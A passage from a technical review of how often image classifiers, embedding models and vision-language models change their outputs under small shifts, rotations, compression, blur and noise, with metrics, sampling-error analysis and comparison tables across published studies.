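FP = 1/(s(k − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)],

where j runs from 2 to k. Noise doesn't build up from frame to frame, so they compare each noisy frame with the clean first one instead.

Comparing neighbouring frames detects flickering labels but largely misses slow drift. Suppose a sequence of 31 frames starts with the original image, and the label changes only once, at frame 16. One of the 30 neighbouring pairs differs, so the flip probability is 3.3%. But 16 of the 30 frames after the original, or 53%, have a different label from it. The second figure matters more for a hash key, because a program has to match an edited copy to the original.

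In ImageNet-P, a classifier's "flip rate" is its flip probability for an edit divided by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, for the same edit. This differs from the flip rate defined above. The mean flip rate, or mFR, averages this ratio over ten kinds of edit and expresses it as a percentage. ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0, meaning it flips 58% as often as AlexNet on average. Zhang also gives its raw flip probability, which is 7.92%. An mFR can exceed 100, as it does for SqueezeNet, a compact network that scores 112.6. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) reports an mFR of 27.8 for a network trained on about a billion Instagram images.

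Dividing by AlexNet's figure stops the hardest edits from dominating the average, but it can reverse the order of the edits. ResNet-50's label flips between neighbouring frames 3.0% of the time for changes of brightness and 11.3% for changes of scale. Its scores after division are 62 for brightness and 48 for scale, which makes brightness look like the bigger problem. The order reverses because AlexNet was much worse at scale, with a flip probability of 23.5%, than at brightness, with 4.9%. Raw flip probabilities should therefore accompany any mFR.

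The top-5 distance measures how much the five leading classes change places. Let σ(i) be the new rank of the class that was in place i. The distance between two frames is then

d = Σᵢ |i − min(σ(i), 6)|,

where i runs from 1 to 5. Any place below the fifth counts as the sixth, so a class that leaves the top five adds the same amount wherever it lands. Swapping the top two classes gives a distance of 2, and reversing the order of all five gives 12. Hendrycks and Dietterich average this over pairs of frames, divide by AlexNet's value, and average over the edits to get the mT5D. It can reveal instability behind an unchanged label, but a swap of the fourth and fifth classes counts as much as a swap of the first and second.

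### Effective invariance

The confidence-based score from *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* is called effective invariance, or EI. If p is the probability of the label for the original and p′ the probability of the label for the edited copy,

EI = √(p · p′) if the two labels are the same, and 0 otherwise.

The invented cat photograph from the first section would score √(0.62 × 0.61) = 0.61 after recompression, 0.50 after brightening and 0 after the shift. The classifier's score is the average over all images.

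The paper contrasts EI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two complete lists of probabilities are. In one example, a classifier gives an image and its copy the same label with high confidence. The EI is 0.630 and the divergence is 0.076. In another, the labels also agree but confidence is low, and the EI is 0.112 and the divergence 0.019. A lower divergence means more similar outputs, so the divergence ranks the second case as more stable, while EI ranks the first as more stable. The paper treats the divergence's ranking as a mistake.

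That is debatable, since the probabilities did change less in the second case. If an edit changes nothing, EI equals the classifier's confidence, so an overconfident classifier scores higher than a cautious one that is just as stable. Reporting the average confidence on the unedited images next to EI would show how much of the score comes from confidence alone. The divergence's weakness is that it can be small even when the label changes, as happens when the top two classes are nearly tied.

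### Manitest and ManiFool

The measures so far use a fixed set of edits. Manitest, the method of Fawzi and Frossard, instead searches for the smallest geometric change that alters an image's label. Its score for an image x is

Δ(x) = min d(e, τ) / ‖x‖ over all transformations τ for which f(x_τ) ≠ f(x),

where x_τ is the transformed image, e is the transformation that changes nothing, d is a distance between transformations, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A higher score means a more invariant classifier, and the classifier's overall score is the average over a sample of images.

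The distance d is difficult to choose. A rotation of 90° and a shift of 50 pixels have no common unit (Kanbak, 2017, *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations*). The pixel difference between the original and the transformed image doesn't work either, because once a white shape on a black background no longer overlaps its old position, moving or turning it further doesn't increase the difference. Fawzi and Frossard therefore transform the image gradually, add up the small pixel differences along the way, and use the length of the shortest such path as the distance.

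Manitest lays a grid over the possible shifts, rotations and changes of scale. It runs the classifier at each grid point, working outwards from the unchanged image in order of distance, until the label changes. This finds the smallest label-changing transformation on the grid, but a smaller one between grid points may also change the label. Fawzi and Frossard used steps of half a pixel for shifts and π/20 radians, or 9°, for rotations. The rotation step is much larger than the 3.6° at which people begin to notice a rotation. A finer grid takes a lot of computation, because the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

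*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool, a method that avoids the grid. At each step, it calculates which pixel change would most quickly reduce the original class's lead over a rival class. It then applies the combination of shift, rotation and scaling that comes closest to this change, and repeats until the label changes. It does this for several of the most probable rival classes and keeps the smallest resulting transformation.

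This is faster, but ManiFool may miss the smallest transformation and so overstate the classifier's invariance. On 1,000 handwritten digits, ManiFool gave an average score of 1.68 for shifts alone, compared with 1.54 for Manitest, and the two took about the same time. For shifts, rotation and scaling together, ManiFool gave 1.26 in 3.1 seconds per image, and Manitest gave 1.25 in 29.5 seconds. ManiFool also must compute gradients inside the network, whereas Manitest needs only the labels.

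Kanbak and colleagues also define a score for random transformations, which is the smallest distance at which at least half of them change the label. This score ranks networks in a slightly different order from the score for the smallest transformation.

Neither method checks whether people still see the same picture. Both fill empty borders with black, which could change the label. Interpreting the scores would require converting the transformations back into degrees and pixels and comparing them with the human thresholds in the previous section.

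### Measures on embeddings

Two different embeddings can produce the same label, so a stable label doesn't guarantee a stable embedding. This matters to anyone who uses embeddings to search for similar images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of how widely the embeddings of an image's edited versions are spread. All three use embeddings scaled to length 1. Let v₁ to vₖ be these embeddings for the original image and its edited versions.

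The first measure uses the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions:

R_cos = (1 − min cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) / 2.

R_cos is 0 if all the embeddings are the same and 1 if two of them point in opposite directions. The second score is half the largest straight-line distance between the embeddings of any two versions. It always equals √R_cos, so both scores rank images in the same order.

The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. It is the smallest r for which some centre c satisfies ‖vᵢ − c‖ ≤ r for every i.

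Liu and colleagues require five properties of such a measure:

1. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean less robustness.
2. It never falls when the range of edits grows.
3. It is 0 if every version has the same embedding as the original.
4. It is 1 if the embeddings of some of the versions cancel out, so that they add up to zero.
5. It stays the same if all the embeddings are rotated together.

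Cosine similarity fails the fourth requirement. Three embeddings spaced 120° apart on a circle add up to zero, so their score should be 1. But the cosine of 120° is −0.5, so R_cos = (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Rescaling can't fix this, because any increasing function that maps 1 to 1 maps 0.75 to less than 1.

DivergenceRadius gives 1. Every embedding satisfies ‖vᵢ − c‖² = 1 − 2vᵢ·c + ‖c‖² ≤ r². Averaging over embeddings that add up to zero removes the middle term and leaves 1 + ‖c‖² ≤ r², so r is at least 1. It is also at most 1, because a ball of radius 1 around the origin contains every embedding.

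The choice makes little difference in practice. Liu and colleagues never encountered this worst case with real edits, and they reached the same conclusions with both measures. Jung's theorem also limits how much the measures can disagree, because the smallest ball's radius is at least half the largest distance between two points and less than 1.42 times that half.

An edit such as compression can be applied at many strengths, so testers have to choose which to try. Testing too few can only make a network look more stable than it is. Liu and colleagues found that five equally spaced strengths gave nearly the full DivergenceRadius, whereas random sampling needed about 20 strengths.

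These measures don't show whether a change in the embedding is large enough to matter. A change of 0.1 is harmless if the nearest other image is 0.8 away, but not if it is 0.05 away. Shifman and Weiss address this with a nearest-neighbour test. They use an image's embedding to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then repeat the search with the shifted copy of the image. The score is the share of pairs for which both searches return the same picture.

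Models whose labels are about equally stable can differ in how stable their nearest neighbours are. With one-pixel shifts, ResNet-50 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, kept their labels in 94.5% and 94.4% of cases, but their nearest neighbours stayed the same in 76.0% and 82.0%. The neighbour score also depends on the image collection. If the collection contains two almost identical pictures, a switch between them counts as a failure even though it hardly matters.

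### Sampling error

Suppose a test applies one edit to each of 1,000 images and finds 60 flips, which is close to what Azulay and Weiss measured in one of their one-pixel tests. The flip rate is 6%, and its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) = 0.0075.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 1.5 percentage points, so it runs from 4.5% to 7.5%. Halving its width takes four times as many images. With all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it would extend 0.2 points either way. If a test of 1,000 images finds no flips, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

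Results from several edits of the same image are not independent. If an image has a small margin, its predicted label tends to flip under many of the edits, so 1,000 images with ten edits each provide less information than 10,000 images with one edit each. The simplest remedy is to calculate each image's flip rate, the share of its edits that change the label, and then calculate the standard error from how much that rate varies between images.

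Two classifiers tested on the same images should be compared image by image. Suppose one flips on 60 of 1,000 images and the other on 45, with 40 images flipping for both. If the results are treated as separate samples, the flip rates differ by 1.5 points with an interval of about 2 points either way, so the difference could be chance. But the 40 shared flips don't affect the difference. Of the other 25 images, 20 flip only for the first classifier and 5 only for the second. Comparing image by image narrows the interval to about 1 point either way, which is good evidence that the second classifier is more stable on images of this kind.

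### Reporting accuracy alongside stability

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless, so stability should be reported with accuracy. Zhang plots stability against accuracy for every network tested. The plots also show trade-offs, such as a modification that raised one network's consistency by 2.2 points but lowered its accuracy on shifted images by 0.6 points.

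It also helps to calculate the flip rate separately for images that the classifier first labelled correctly and those it first labelled wrongly. A flip in the first group is always an error by the official labels. In the second group, it may correct a mistake or replace one wrong label with another. If a is the accuracy on the original images, the two rates combine as follows:

flip rate = a × (rate for correct images) + (1 − a) × (rate for wrong images).

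The overall flip rate can be misleading when classifiers differ in accuracy. Suppose classifier A is 80% accurate and flips on 4% of the images it first gets right and 20% of those it first gets wrong, for an overall rate of 7.2%. Classifier B is 60% accurate and flips on 3% and 15%, for an overall rate of 7.8%. B has the lower rate in both groups but the higher rate overall, because it gets more images wrong and both classifiers flip more often on those images.

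Even the separate rates don't prove that B is more stable, because the images B gets right may be easier than those A gets right. A fairer comparison uses only images that both label correctly. For hash keys, the overall flip rate is still the relevant measure, because a wrong label works as well as a correct one if it doesn't change.

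## How often shifts, resizing and rotation change the label

When Shifman and Weiss moved ordinary photographs by one pixel, five well-known networks changed their labels about 2% to 6% of the time. Label changes are more common when a photograph fills only a small part of the image, when the edit is a rotation, and when an adversary chooses the shift.

### One-pixel changes to crops and framed pictures

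The best-known early measurements come from Azulay and Weiss, who took 1,000 random ImageNet validation images and made a one-pixel change to each in four ways:

1. They cut a random square out of the photograph and resized it to fit the network, then did the same with the square moved one pixel diagonally.
2. They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black 224-pixel square, and moved it by one pixel.
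3. They repeated the second test, but filled the black area with a weighted average of the nearest picture pixels.
4. They left the small photograph where it was on the black square and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 pixels to 101.

The tests covered three networks from each of two software packages, Keras and PyTorch. The flip rate for the convolutional networks VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 was 5% to 14% on crops and 11% to 29% on pictures in black frames.

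The PyTorch version of ResNet-50 changed its label on 6.1% of crops and 20% of framed pictures, and the Keras version on 14% and 29%. The two versions have the same architecture but different trained weights, so knowing the architecture isn't enough to predict how often the label will change. In the PyTorch version, the mean absolute change in probability rose from 0.04 on crops to 0.086 on framed pictures, which suggests that the extra label changes didn't all come from pictures where the top two labels were nearly tied.

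When the framed picture nearly filled the square, at about 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift or enlargement changed the label roughly 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate for the newer networks was roughly 30%.

The training images for these networks did not include small photographs in black frames, so the high flip rates may not apply to normal use. Azulay and Weiss raise this objection and respond by distinguishing full from partial invariance. Full invariance holds for any pattern, while partial invariance holds only for patterns that resemble the training images. A classifier that used only the strength of each spatial frequency, and ignored its position, would be fully invariant. The framed pictures show that the networks are not fully invariant.

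This is a good argument that a convolutional design does not guarantee invariance, but the practical objection still holds. The crop results are a better guide for classifying ordinary photographs. The framed results are more relevant to screenshots and collages, where a photograph may take up a small part of the image.

The crop test also has a weakness, because a random square can cut off part of the object and moving the square changes what is visible at the border. Some of the label changes may therefore be reasonable.

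### Realistic shifts with the object in view

Shifman and Weiss chose their photographs so that a label change couldn't result from the object leaving the frame. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, took a 224-pixel crop, and moved the crop to produce a realistic shift. They picked 1,000 photographs at random from those in ImageNet whose object stays inside every possible crop. Photographs with objects near the border may be less stable, so the flip rate for all photographs could be higher.

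They compared ResNet-50, two sizes of ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), OpenCLIP and DINOv2. ResNet-50 and OpenCLIP changed their labels after about 5.5% of random one-pixel shifts, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for crops with the PyTorch version of ResNet-50. DINOv2 changed its label after 2.4% of shifts, and the large ConvNeXt after 2.1%.

Allowing shifts of up to nine pixels raised ResNet-50's flip rate only from 5.5% to 8.4%, and DINOv2's from 2.4% to 4.1%. People can see a nine-pixel shift when the two crops are side by side, but would still recognise the same photograph.

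The worst-case results are much lower. DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel shift for 93.5% of the photographs, and under every shift of up to nine pixels for 84.2%. The photographs that fail tend to fail under several shifts. If each of the eight one-pixel shifts (counting diagonals) had changed the labels of different photographs, about 19% would have failed, rather than 6.5%.

Label changes are even more clearly concentrated in a minority of photographs at nine pixels, where there are 360 possible shifts. About 16% of the photographs account for all of DINOv2's label changes, and these photographs change label under roughly a quarter of the shifts on average. The 4.1% flip rate is therefore an average over photographs with very different risks.

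These results count against some researchers' expectation that very large training sets would solve this problem. OpenCLIP trained on two billion pairs of images and texts, but its labels were no more stable than those of ResNet-50, which trained only on ImageNet. In the worst case at nine pixels they were less stable, at 65.3% against 69.8%. Shifman and Weiss measured OpenCLIP's accuracy with a vote among nearest neighbours, but used a trained final layer for most other networks. If OpenCLIP's labels also came from this vote, the method may explain part of its poor result. The large ConvNeXt, which also trained only on ImageNet, was about as stable as DINOv2. The 0.3-point gap between them at one pixel is too small to rank them on 1,000 photographs.

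### Why the label can be stable when the nearest neighbour isn't

In Shifman and Weiss's nearest-neighbour test, which looks for the most similar picture of the same class, the nearest neighbour changed much more often than the label. For DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift left the nearest neighbour unchanged 84.8% of the time and the label unchanged 97.6% of the time. In the worst case, those figures fell to 62.4% and 93.5% of photographs. At nine pixels, the worst-case figure for the nearest neighbour was 26.9%.

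These results are compatible because the label changes only when the embedding crosses into another class's region, whereas the nearest neighbour changes when the embedding ends up closer to another picture of the same class. With 1,300 such pictures, a small movement is often enough to change the nearest neighbour.

Suppose a photograph of a golf ball has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with picture A and 0.80 with picture B, and the top class leads the second by a margin of 5. A one-pixel shift changes the similarities to 0.80 and 0.81 and the margin to 4.9. The nearest neighbour changes from A to B, but the label stays the same because the margin is still far from zero.

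Shifman and Weiss computed DINOv2's embedding for 1,024 different crops of a photograph of a lens cap. The nearest neighbour alternated between four pictures, all of which resembled the original, so the embedding still represented the scene sensibly.

Shifman and Weiss found that at least one of the eight one-pixel shifts changes the nearest neighbour for about 40% of test photographs. They call this a significant change in the representation, which is too strong, because a very small change in the representation may be enough to change the nearest neighbour.

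The test also leaves the photograph itself out of the collection. A program searching for the original of an edited copy would use a collection that contains the original, and the original should normally match much more closely than any other picture. The 62.4% therefore does not estimate how often such a search would succeed.

DINOv2's nearest neighbour was more stable on Places365, a dataset of scene images. It stayed the same after 88.8% of random one-pixel shifts, even though DINOv2's accuracy was only 49%.

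### Vision transformers and the position of the patches

Shifting an image by a few pixels changes which parts of it fall into each of a vision transformer's patches. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) found that the position of the patch grid affects DINOv2's and DINOv3's predictions for individual pixels, but didn't measure labels for whole images.

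Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested XCiT, a vision transformer that also contains convolutional layers. Under random cyclic shifts, the small version kept its label 91.4% of the time and the even smaller "nano" version 83.7%. The rates were slightly lower when the shifts included half a pixel. They may also differ somewhat for realistic shifts. Shifman and Weiss found that realistic one-pixel shifts changed the label 1% of the time even in a network designed to ignore cyclic shifts.

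How often the label changes depends heavily on the set of classes. Michaeli and Soudry fine-tuned the small XCiT on three other datasets and repeated the test. The label stayed the same 98.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, 95.4% on a dataset of car models, and 87.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy fell in the same order, at 98.2%, 92.6% and 85.6%. A flip rate measured on ImageNet therefore may not hold for the same architecture with other classes.

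They also compared four transformers under realistic shifts of up to six pixels, this time by worst-case accuracy. The plain vision transformer, ViT-Base, lost the most accuracy, although it had about three times as many parameters as any of the others. Similarly, Shifman and Weiss found that a plain vision transformer had the least stable nearest neighbours of all the networks they tested. But when Michaeli and Soudry moved images by fractions of a pixel, ViT-Base did better than ordinary XCiT and the other two transformers. The kind of shift can therefore change which network looks more stable.

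### Rotations and larger shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to 24 pixels, roughly a tenth of the image's width. People easily notice a 30° rotation but still recognise the photograph. To find the worst case for each image, Engstrom and colleagues tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts.

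ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.0% on unedited images, 63.4% after a random combination of shift and rotation, and 31.4% in the worst case, where an image counts as correct only if it is labelled correctly under all 775 combinations. Those combinations include the unedited image, so dividing 31.4 by 76.0 gives the share of initially correct images that kept their label under every combination, which is 41%. The same calculation gives 80% for shifts alone and 59% for rotations alone.

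Accuracy after random edits gives only an upper limit on the share of initially correct images that kept their label, because some images may have been classified correctly only after the edit. That limit is 83% for a random combination of edits, 96% for shifts alone and 89% for rotations alone, so rotation probably changes the label more often than shifting does.

An adversary can lower accuracy to 47.8% by picking the worst of ten random combinations, without trying all 775. A search that used the network's gradients lowered it only to 63.1%, no better than a single random combination, because it often got stuck. This is a reason to be cautious about ManiFool, which also relies on gradients.

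The rotation angles that cause errors are often scattered. A network may mislabel a photograph at one angle, label it correctly at a larger one, and mislabel it again at a still larger one. Testing only the largest angle would miss many failures.

Rotations and shifts also push content out of the frame, which could explain some of the errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost, and trained another ResNet-50 on such images. Its accuracy fell from 73.6% to 15.4% in the worst case, which is worse than before, so lost content is not the main cause. The result also weakens the objection to Azulay and Weiss's framed pictures, since this network had trained on images with black borders and was still very sensitive to shifts.

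In *Prune-and-Merge*, Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Rotation changed the label of 4.7% of images for ViT-Base and 18.6% for the much smaller ViT-Tiny. Mirroring changed the label of 1.1% and 3.6%, respectively. They don't state the angle of rotation, so the rotation figures can't be compared with those of Engstrom and colleagues. Using only 100 classes probably also makes label changes less frequent, because many pairs of similar classes are missing.

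Vatsal and colleagues also tested speeding up these networks by discarding or merging patches. Keeping half of the patches at each of three layers lowered ViT-Base's accuracy only from 95.5% to 93.6%, but it doubled the flip rate under rotation to 9.4% and raised the rate under mirroring to 5.2%. Stability is therefore worth measuring again after speeding up a network this way.

### Models that answer questions about images

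Many current systems combine an image network with a language model and answer questions in words. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The smallest Qwen3-VL model changed its answer after 6.2% of horizontal cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, and for 16.8% of images at least one shift changed the answer. Rotations of 30° in either direction changed 12.2% of answers.

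Shrinking images to 90% of their size and then enlarging them back to the original size changed 7.9% of the predicted labels. Every object stays in the same place at the same size, so the changes probably come from the slight loss of detail in resampling. This loss may also explain some of the label changes after resizing.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of these label changes. In one set of 27,944 comparisons, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

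Larger models were not more stable. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 answered more questions correctly than the 4-billion-parameter version, but shifts changed its answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the smaller version. Among the image classifiers above, the larger versions of ConvNeXt, XCiT and ViT were more stable than the smaller ones. This difference from the classifiers may come from the language model or from the task. Some questions are about the positions of objects, and rotating the image or wrapping its edge around can change the correct answer.

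Wani and colleagues also measured how far these edits moved the smallest Qwen3-VL model's internal representation. Shifts moved it by an average of 4% of the typical distance between unrelated images, and rotations by 9%. As with DINOv2's nearest neighbours, a small movement can change the output if the top two options are nearly tied.

### The measurements side by side

The table shows consistency under random edits and worst-case stability, as percentages, for the output each study measured. The rows for Engstrom and colleagues cover only images that the network labelled correctly before the edits.

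| Model | Edit | Output | Random edit | Worst case | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | Crop moved 1 pixel | Label | 93.9 | – | Azulay and Weiss |
| ResNet-50, Keras | Crop moved 1 pixel | Label | 86 | – | Azulay and Weiss |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | Small framed picture moved 1 pixel | Label | 80 | – | Azulay and Weiss |
| ResNet-50, Keras | Small framed picture moved 1 pixel | Label | 71 | – | Azulay and Weiss |
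| ResNet-50 | Realistic shift, 1 pixel | Label | 94.5 | 86.5 | Shifman and Weiss |
| ConvNeXt, large | Realistic shift, 1 pixel | Label | 97.9 | 94.4 | Shifman and Weiss |
| OpenCLIP | Realistic shift, 1 pixel | Label | 94.4 | 85.4 | Shifman and Weiss |
| DINOv2 | Realistic shift, 1 pixel | Label | 97.6 | 93.5 | Shifman and Weiss |
| DINOv2 | Realistic shift, up to 9 pixels | Label | 95.9 | 84.2 | Shifman and Weiss |
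| DINOv2 | Realistic shift, 1 pixel | Nearest neighbour | 84.8 | 62.4 | Shifman and Weiss |
| DINOv2 | Realistic shift, up to 9 pixels | Nearest neighbour | 74.8 | 26.9 | Shifman and Weiss |
| XCiT, small | Cyclic shift | Label | 91.4 | – | Michaeli and Soudry |
| ResNet-50 | Shift, up to 24 pixels | Label | At most 96 | 80 | Engstrom and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Rotation, up to 30° | Label | At most 89 | 59 | Engstrom and colleagues |
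| ResNet-50 | Both together | Label | At most 83 | 41 | Engstrom and colleagues |
| ViT-Base | Rotation, angle not stated | Label, 100 classes | 95.3 | – | Vatsal and colleagues |
| ViT-Tiny | Rotation, angle not stated | Label, 100 classes | 81.4 | – | Vatsal and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | Cyclic shift, 4 to 16 pixels | Answer | 93.8 | 83.2 | Wani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | Rotation, 30° either way | Answer | 87.8 | 83.4 | Wani and colleagues |
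| Gemma-3, 12 billion | Cyclic shift, 4 to 16 pixels | Answer | 85.5 | 64.5 | Wani and colleagues |

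## How often compression, lighting, blur and cameras change the label

Edits that leave every object in place can also change an image's label. In tests of ResNet-50, faint noise changed the label of about one photograph in seven, and a small shift in brightness changed about one in 33. Newer networks are more stable, but many studies of them report the loss in accuracy rather than how often labels change, and the two can differ a lot.

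### ImageNet-P and larger training sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich published their ImageNet-P results in 2019 relative to AlexNet. They also gave AlexNet's flip probabilities, so multiplying the two gives the actual flip rates. The table lists these rates for the six edits that don't move the image, with all figures in percent.

| Edit | AlexNet | SqueezeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.7 | 34.8 | 14.0 |
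| Shot noise (as in dim light) | 30.1 | 42.1 | 17.4 |
| Motion blur | 9.3 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Zoom blur | 5.9 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Snow | 11.9 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Brightness | 4.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

The noise rows compare each copy with the clean photograph, but the other rows compare neighbouring frames, so the table doesn't prove that noise is worse than blur.

SqueezeNet is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs, at 58.2% against 56.5%, yet noise changes its label 40% to 47% more often.

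Later work mostly reports the mean flip rate (mFR), which averages the ratio of a model's flip rate to AlexNet's over all ten edits, including those that move the image. Orhan found that training a ResNeXt-101, a successor to ResNet, on about a billion Instagram photographs before ImageNet lowered its mFR from 46.1 to 38.8.

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used 300 million photographs without their labels. One network assigned labels to them, and another learned to give the same labels to randomly edited copies. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared a vision transformer with BiT, an enlarged ResNet. Both networks had trained on the full ImageNet collection.

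| Network | Training images | mFR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 58.0 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 46.1 | Orhan |
| ResNeXt-101, same size | Plus about 1 billion from Instagram | 38.8 | Orhan |
| ResNeXt-101, largest | Plus about 1 billion from Instagram | 27.8 | Orhan |
| BiT | Full ImageNet collection | 50.0 | Paul and Chen |
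| Vision transformer, large | Full ImageNet collection | 33.1 | Paul and Chen |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 27.2 | Xie and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Plus 300 million unlabelled | 14.2 | Xie and colleagues |

AlexNet's flip probability averages 14.0% over the ten edits, so an mFR of 14.2 means roughly 2% of comparisons give a different label. For ResNet-50, about 8% of comparisons do.

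More training data improved stability in both comparisons that kept the architecture fixed, but other factors also matter. EfficientNet-L2 trained on ImageNet alone was as stable as the largest ResNeXt-101 trained with a billion extra photographs. BiT was less stable than the ImageNet-only ResNeXt-101, despite having about ten times as many training images. BiT and the vision transformer were almost equally accurate, at 84.7% and 85.2%, but BiT's labels flipped about 50% more often. Their training methods also differed, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap.

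The gain that Xie and colleagues report is partly a result of practice. Their random edits included shifts, which ImageNet-P also tests.

### CLIP and DINOv2 under nine kinds of edit

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested four CLIP networks and two DINOv2 networks on nine kinds of edit. The photographs came from ImageNet, Food101 (101 classes of food) and NYU-Depth V2 (indoor scenes for estimating distances). For each image, they used DivergenceRadius to measure how widely the embeddings of the edited versions were spread.

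Vision transformers had more stable embeddings than ResNets of similar size for every edit and every dataset. Size had no consistent effect. The larger CLIP networks were generally less stable than the smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 network was more stable than the smaller one.

The training method didn't have a consistent effect either. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for a CLIP network of the same architecture and size. Under defocus blur, the order reversed, with 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. DINOv2 also moved less than CLIP under changes of brightness and contrast, fog, noise and glass blur, which imitates frosted glass.

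Liu and colleagues conclude that these networks generally lack robustness, but the radii alone don't prove it. If an image has a radius of 0.146, any two versions of it have a cosine similarity of at least 0.957. Whether that is a large difference depends on how close the embeddings of other images are. The accuracy of classifiers that use the embeddings is better evidence.

They tested two such classifiers. One was zero-shot and based on CLIP, with 68.4% accuracy on unedited ImageNet photographs and 92.0% on Food101. The other added a trained final layer to the largest DINOv2 network and reached 86.6% and 94.1%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each lost, averaged over the range of strengths.

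| Edit | Range, mildest to strongest | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet, DINOv2 | Food101, CLIP | Food101, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 70 to 30 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Brightness | 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 0.3 of the original | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Defocus blur | Disk size 1 to 5 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.01 to 0.05 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
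| Fog | Density 0.5 to 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Frost | Weight 0.2 to 0.6 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.02 to 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Glass blur | Standard deviation 0.2 to 1.0 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

The largest loss on ImageNet was 9.4 points, when glass blur took the zero-shot classifier from 68.4% to 59.0%. The DINOv2 classifier lost less than half as much. The two classifiers differ in both the network and the final step, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap.

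Fewer classes do not necessarily make labels more stable. The DINOv2 classifier lost more accuracy on Food101 than on ImageNet under every edit, even though Food101 has about a tenth as many classes.

Many of these edits are easy to see. The strongest brightness setting adds 0.5 to each pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity). The strongest contrast setting removes 70% of each pixel's difference from the average, leaving a flat, grey picture. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 changes a typical pixel by about 25 steps out of 255. Fog and frost add things that weren't in the photograph. A casual viewer might miss only the mildest settings of some edits, such as noise of 0.02. The losses are averages over the whole range, so they apply to edits that leave the picture usually recognisable to people, not to invisible edits.

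Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. Across the nine edits, the correlation between the average radius and the average loss of accuracy was 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset and classifier. A line fitted to half of the images predicted the accuracy on the other half well. This makes the radius useful for estimating the loss of accuracy on photographs that have no official labels.

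The match between embedding shift and accuracy loss is inexact. On ImageNet, defocus blur moved the CLIP network's embeddings the most, but glass blur reduced the zero-shot classifier's accuracy the most. The relationship also concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't show which photographs will change label.

### Accuracy losses and flip rates

Accuracy losses and flip rates count different label changes. If each term below is a share of all images, then

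accuracy loss = (right to wrong) − (wrong to right),

flip rate = (right to wrong) + (wrong to right) + (wrong to another wrong).

The flip rate can't be smaller than the accuracy loss, so glass blur must have changed at least 9.4% of the zero-shot classifier's ImageNet labels on average. It may have changed many more. If 12% of labels went from right to wrong, 2.6% from wrong to right, and 8% from one wrong label to another, accuracy would still fall by 9.4 points, but the flip rate would be 22.6%.

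A small loss in accuracy is even less informative about how often labels change. Contrast changes lowered the zero-shot classifier's accuracy by only 1.1 points, but it had mislabeled 31.6% of the unedited photographs, and the edits could have switched any number of those to a different wrong label. Ranking edits by lost accuracy may therefore give a different order than ranking them by flip rate. Any label change is a failure for a hash key, so the published accuracy losses understate the failure rate.

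### Five phones in front of one screen

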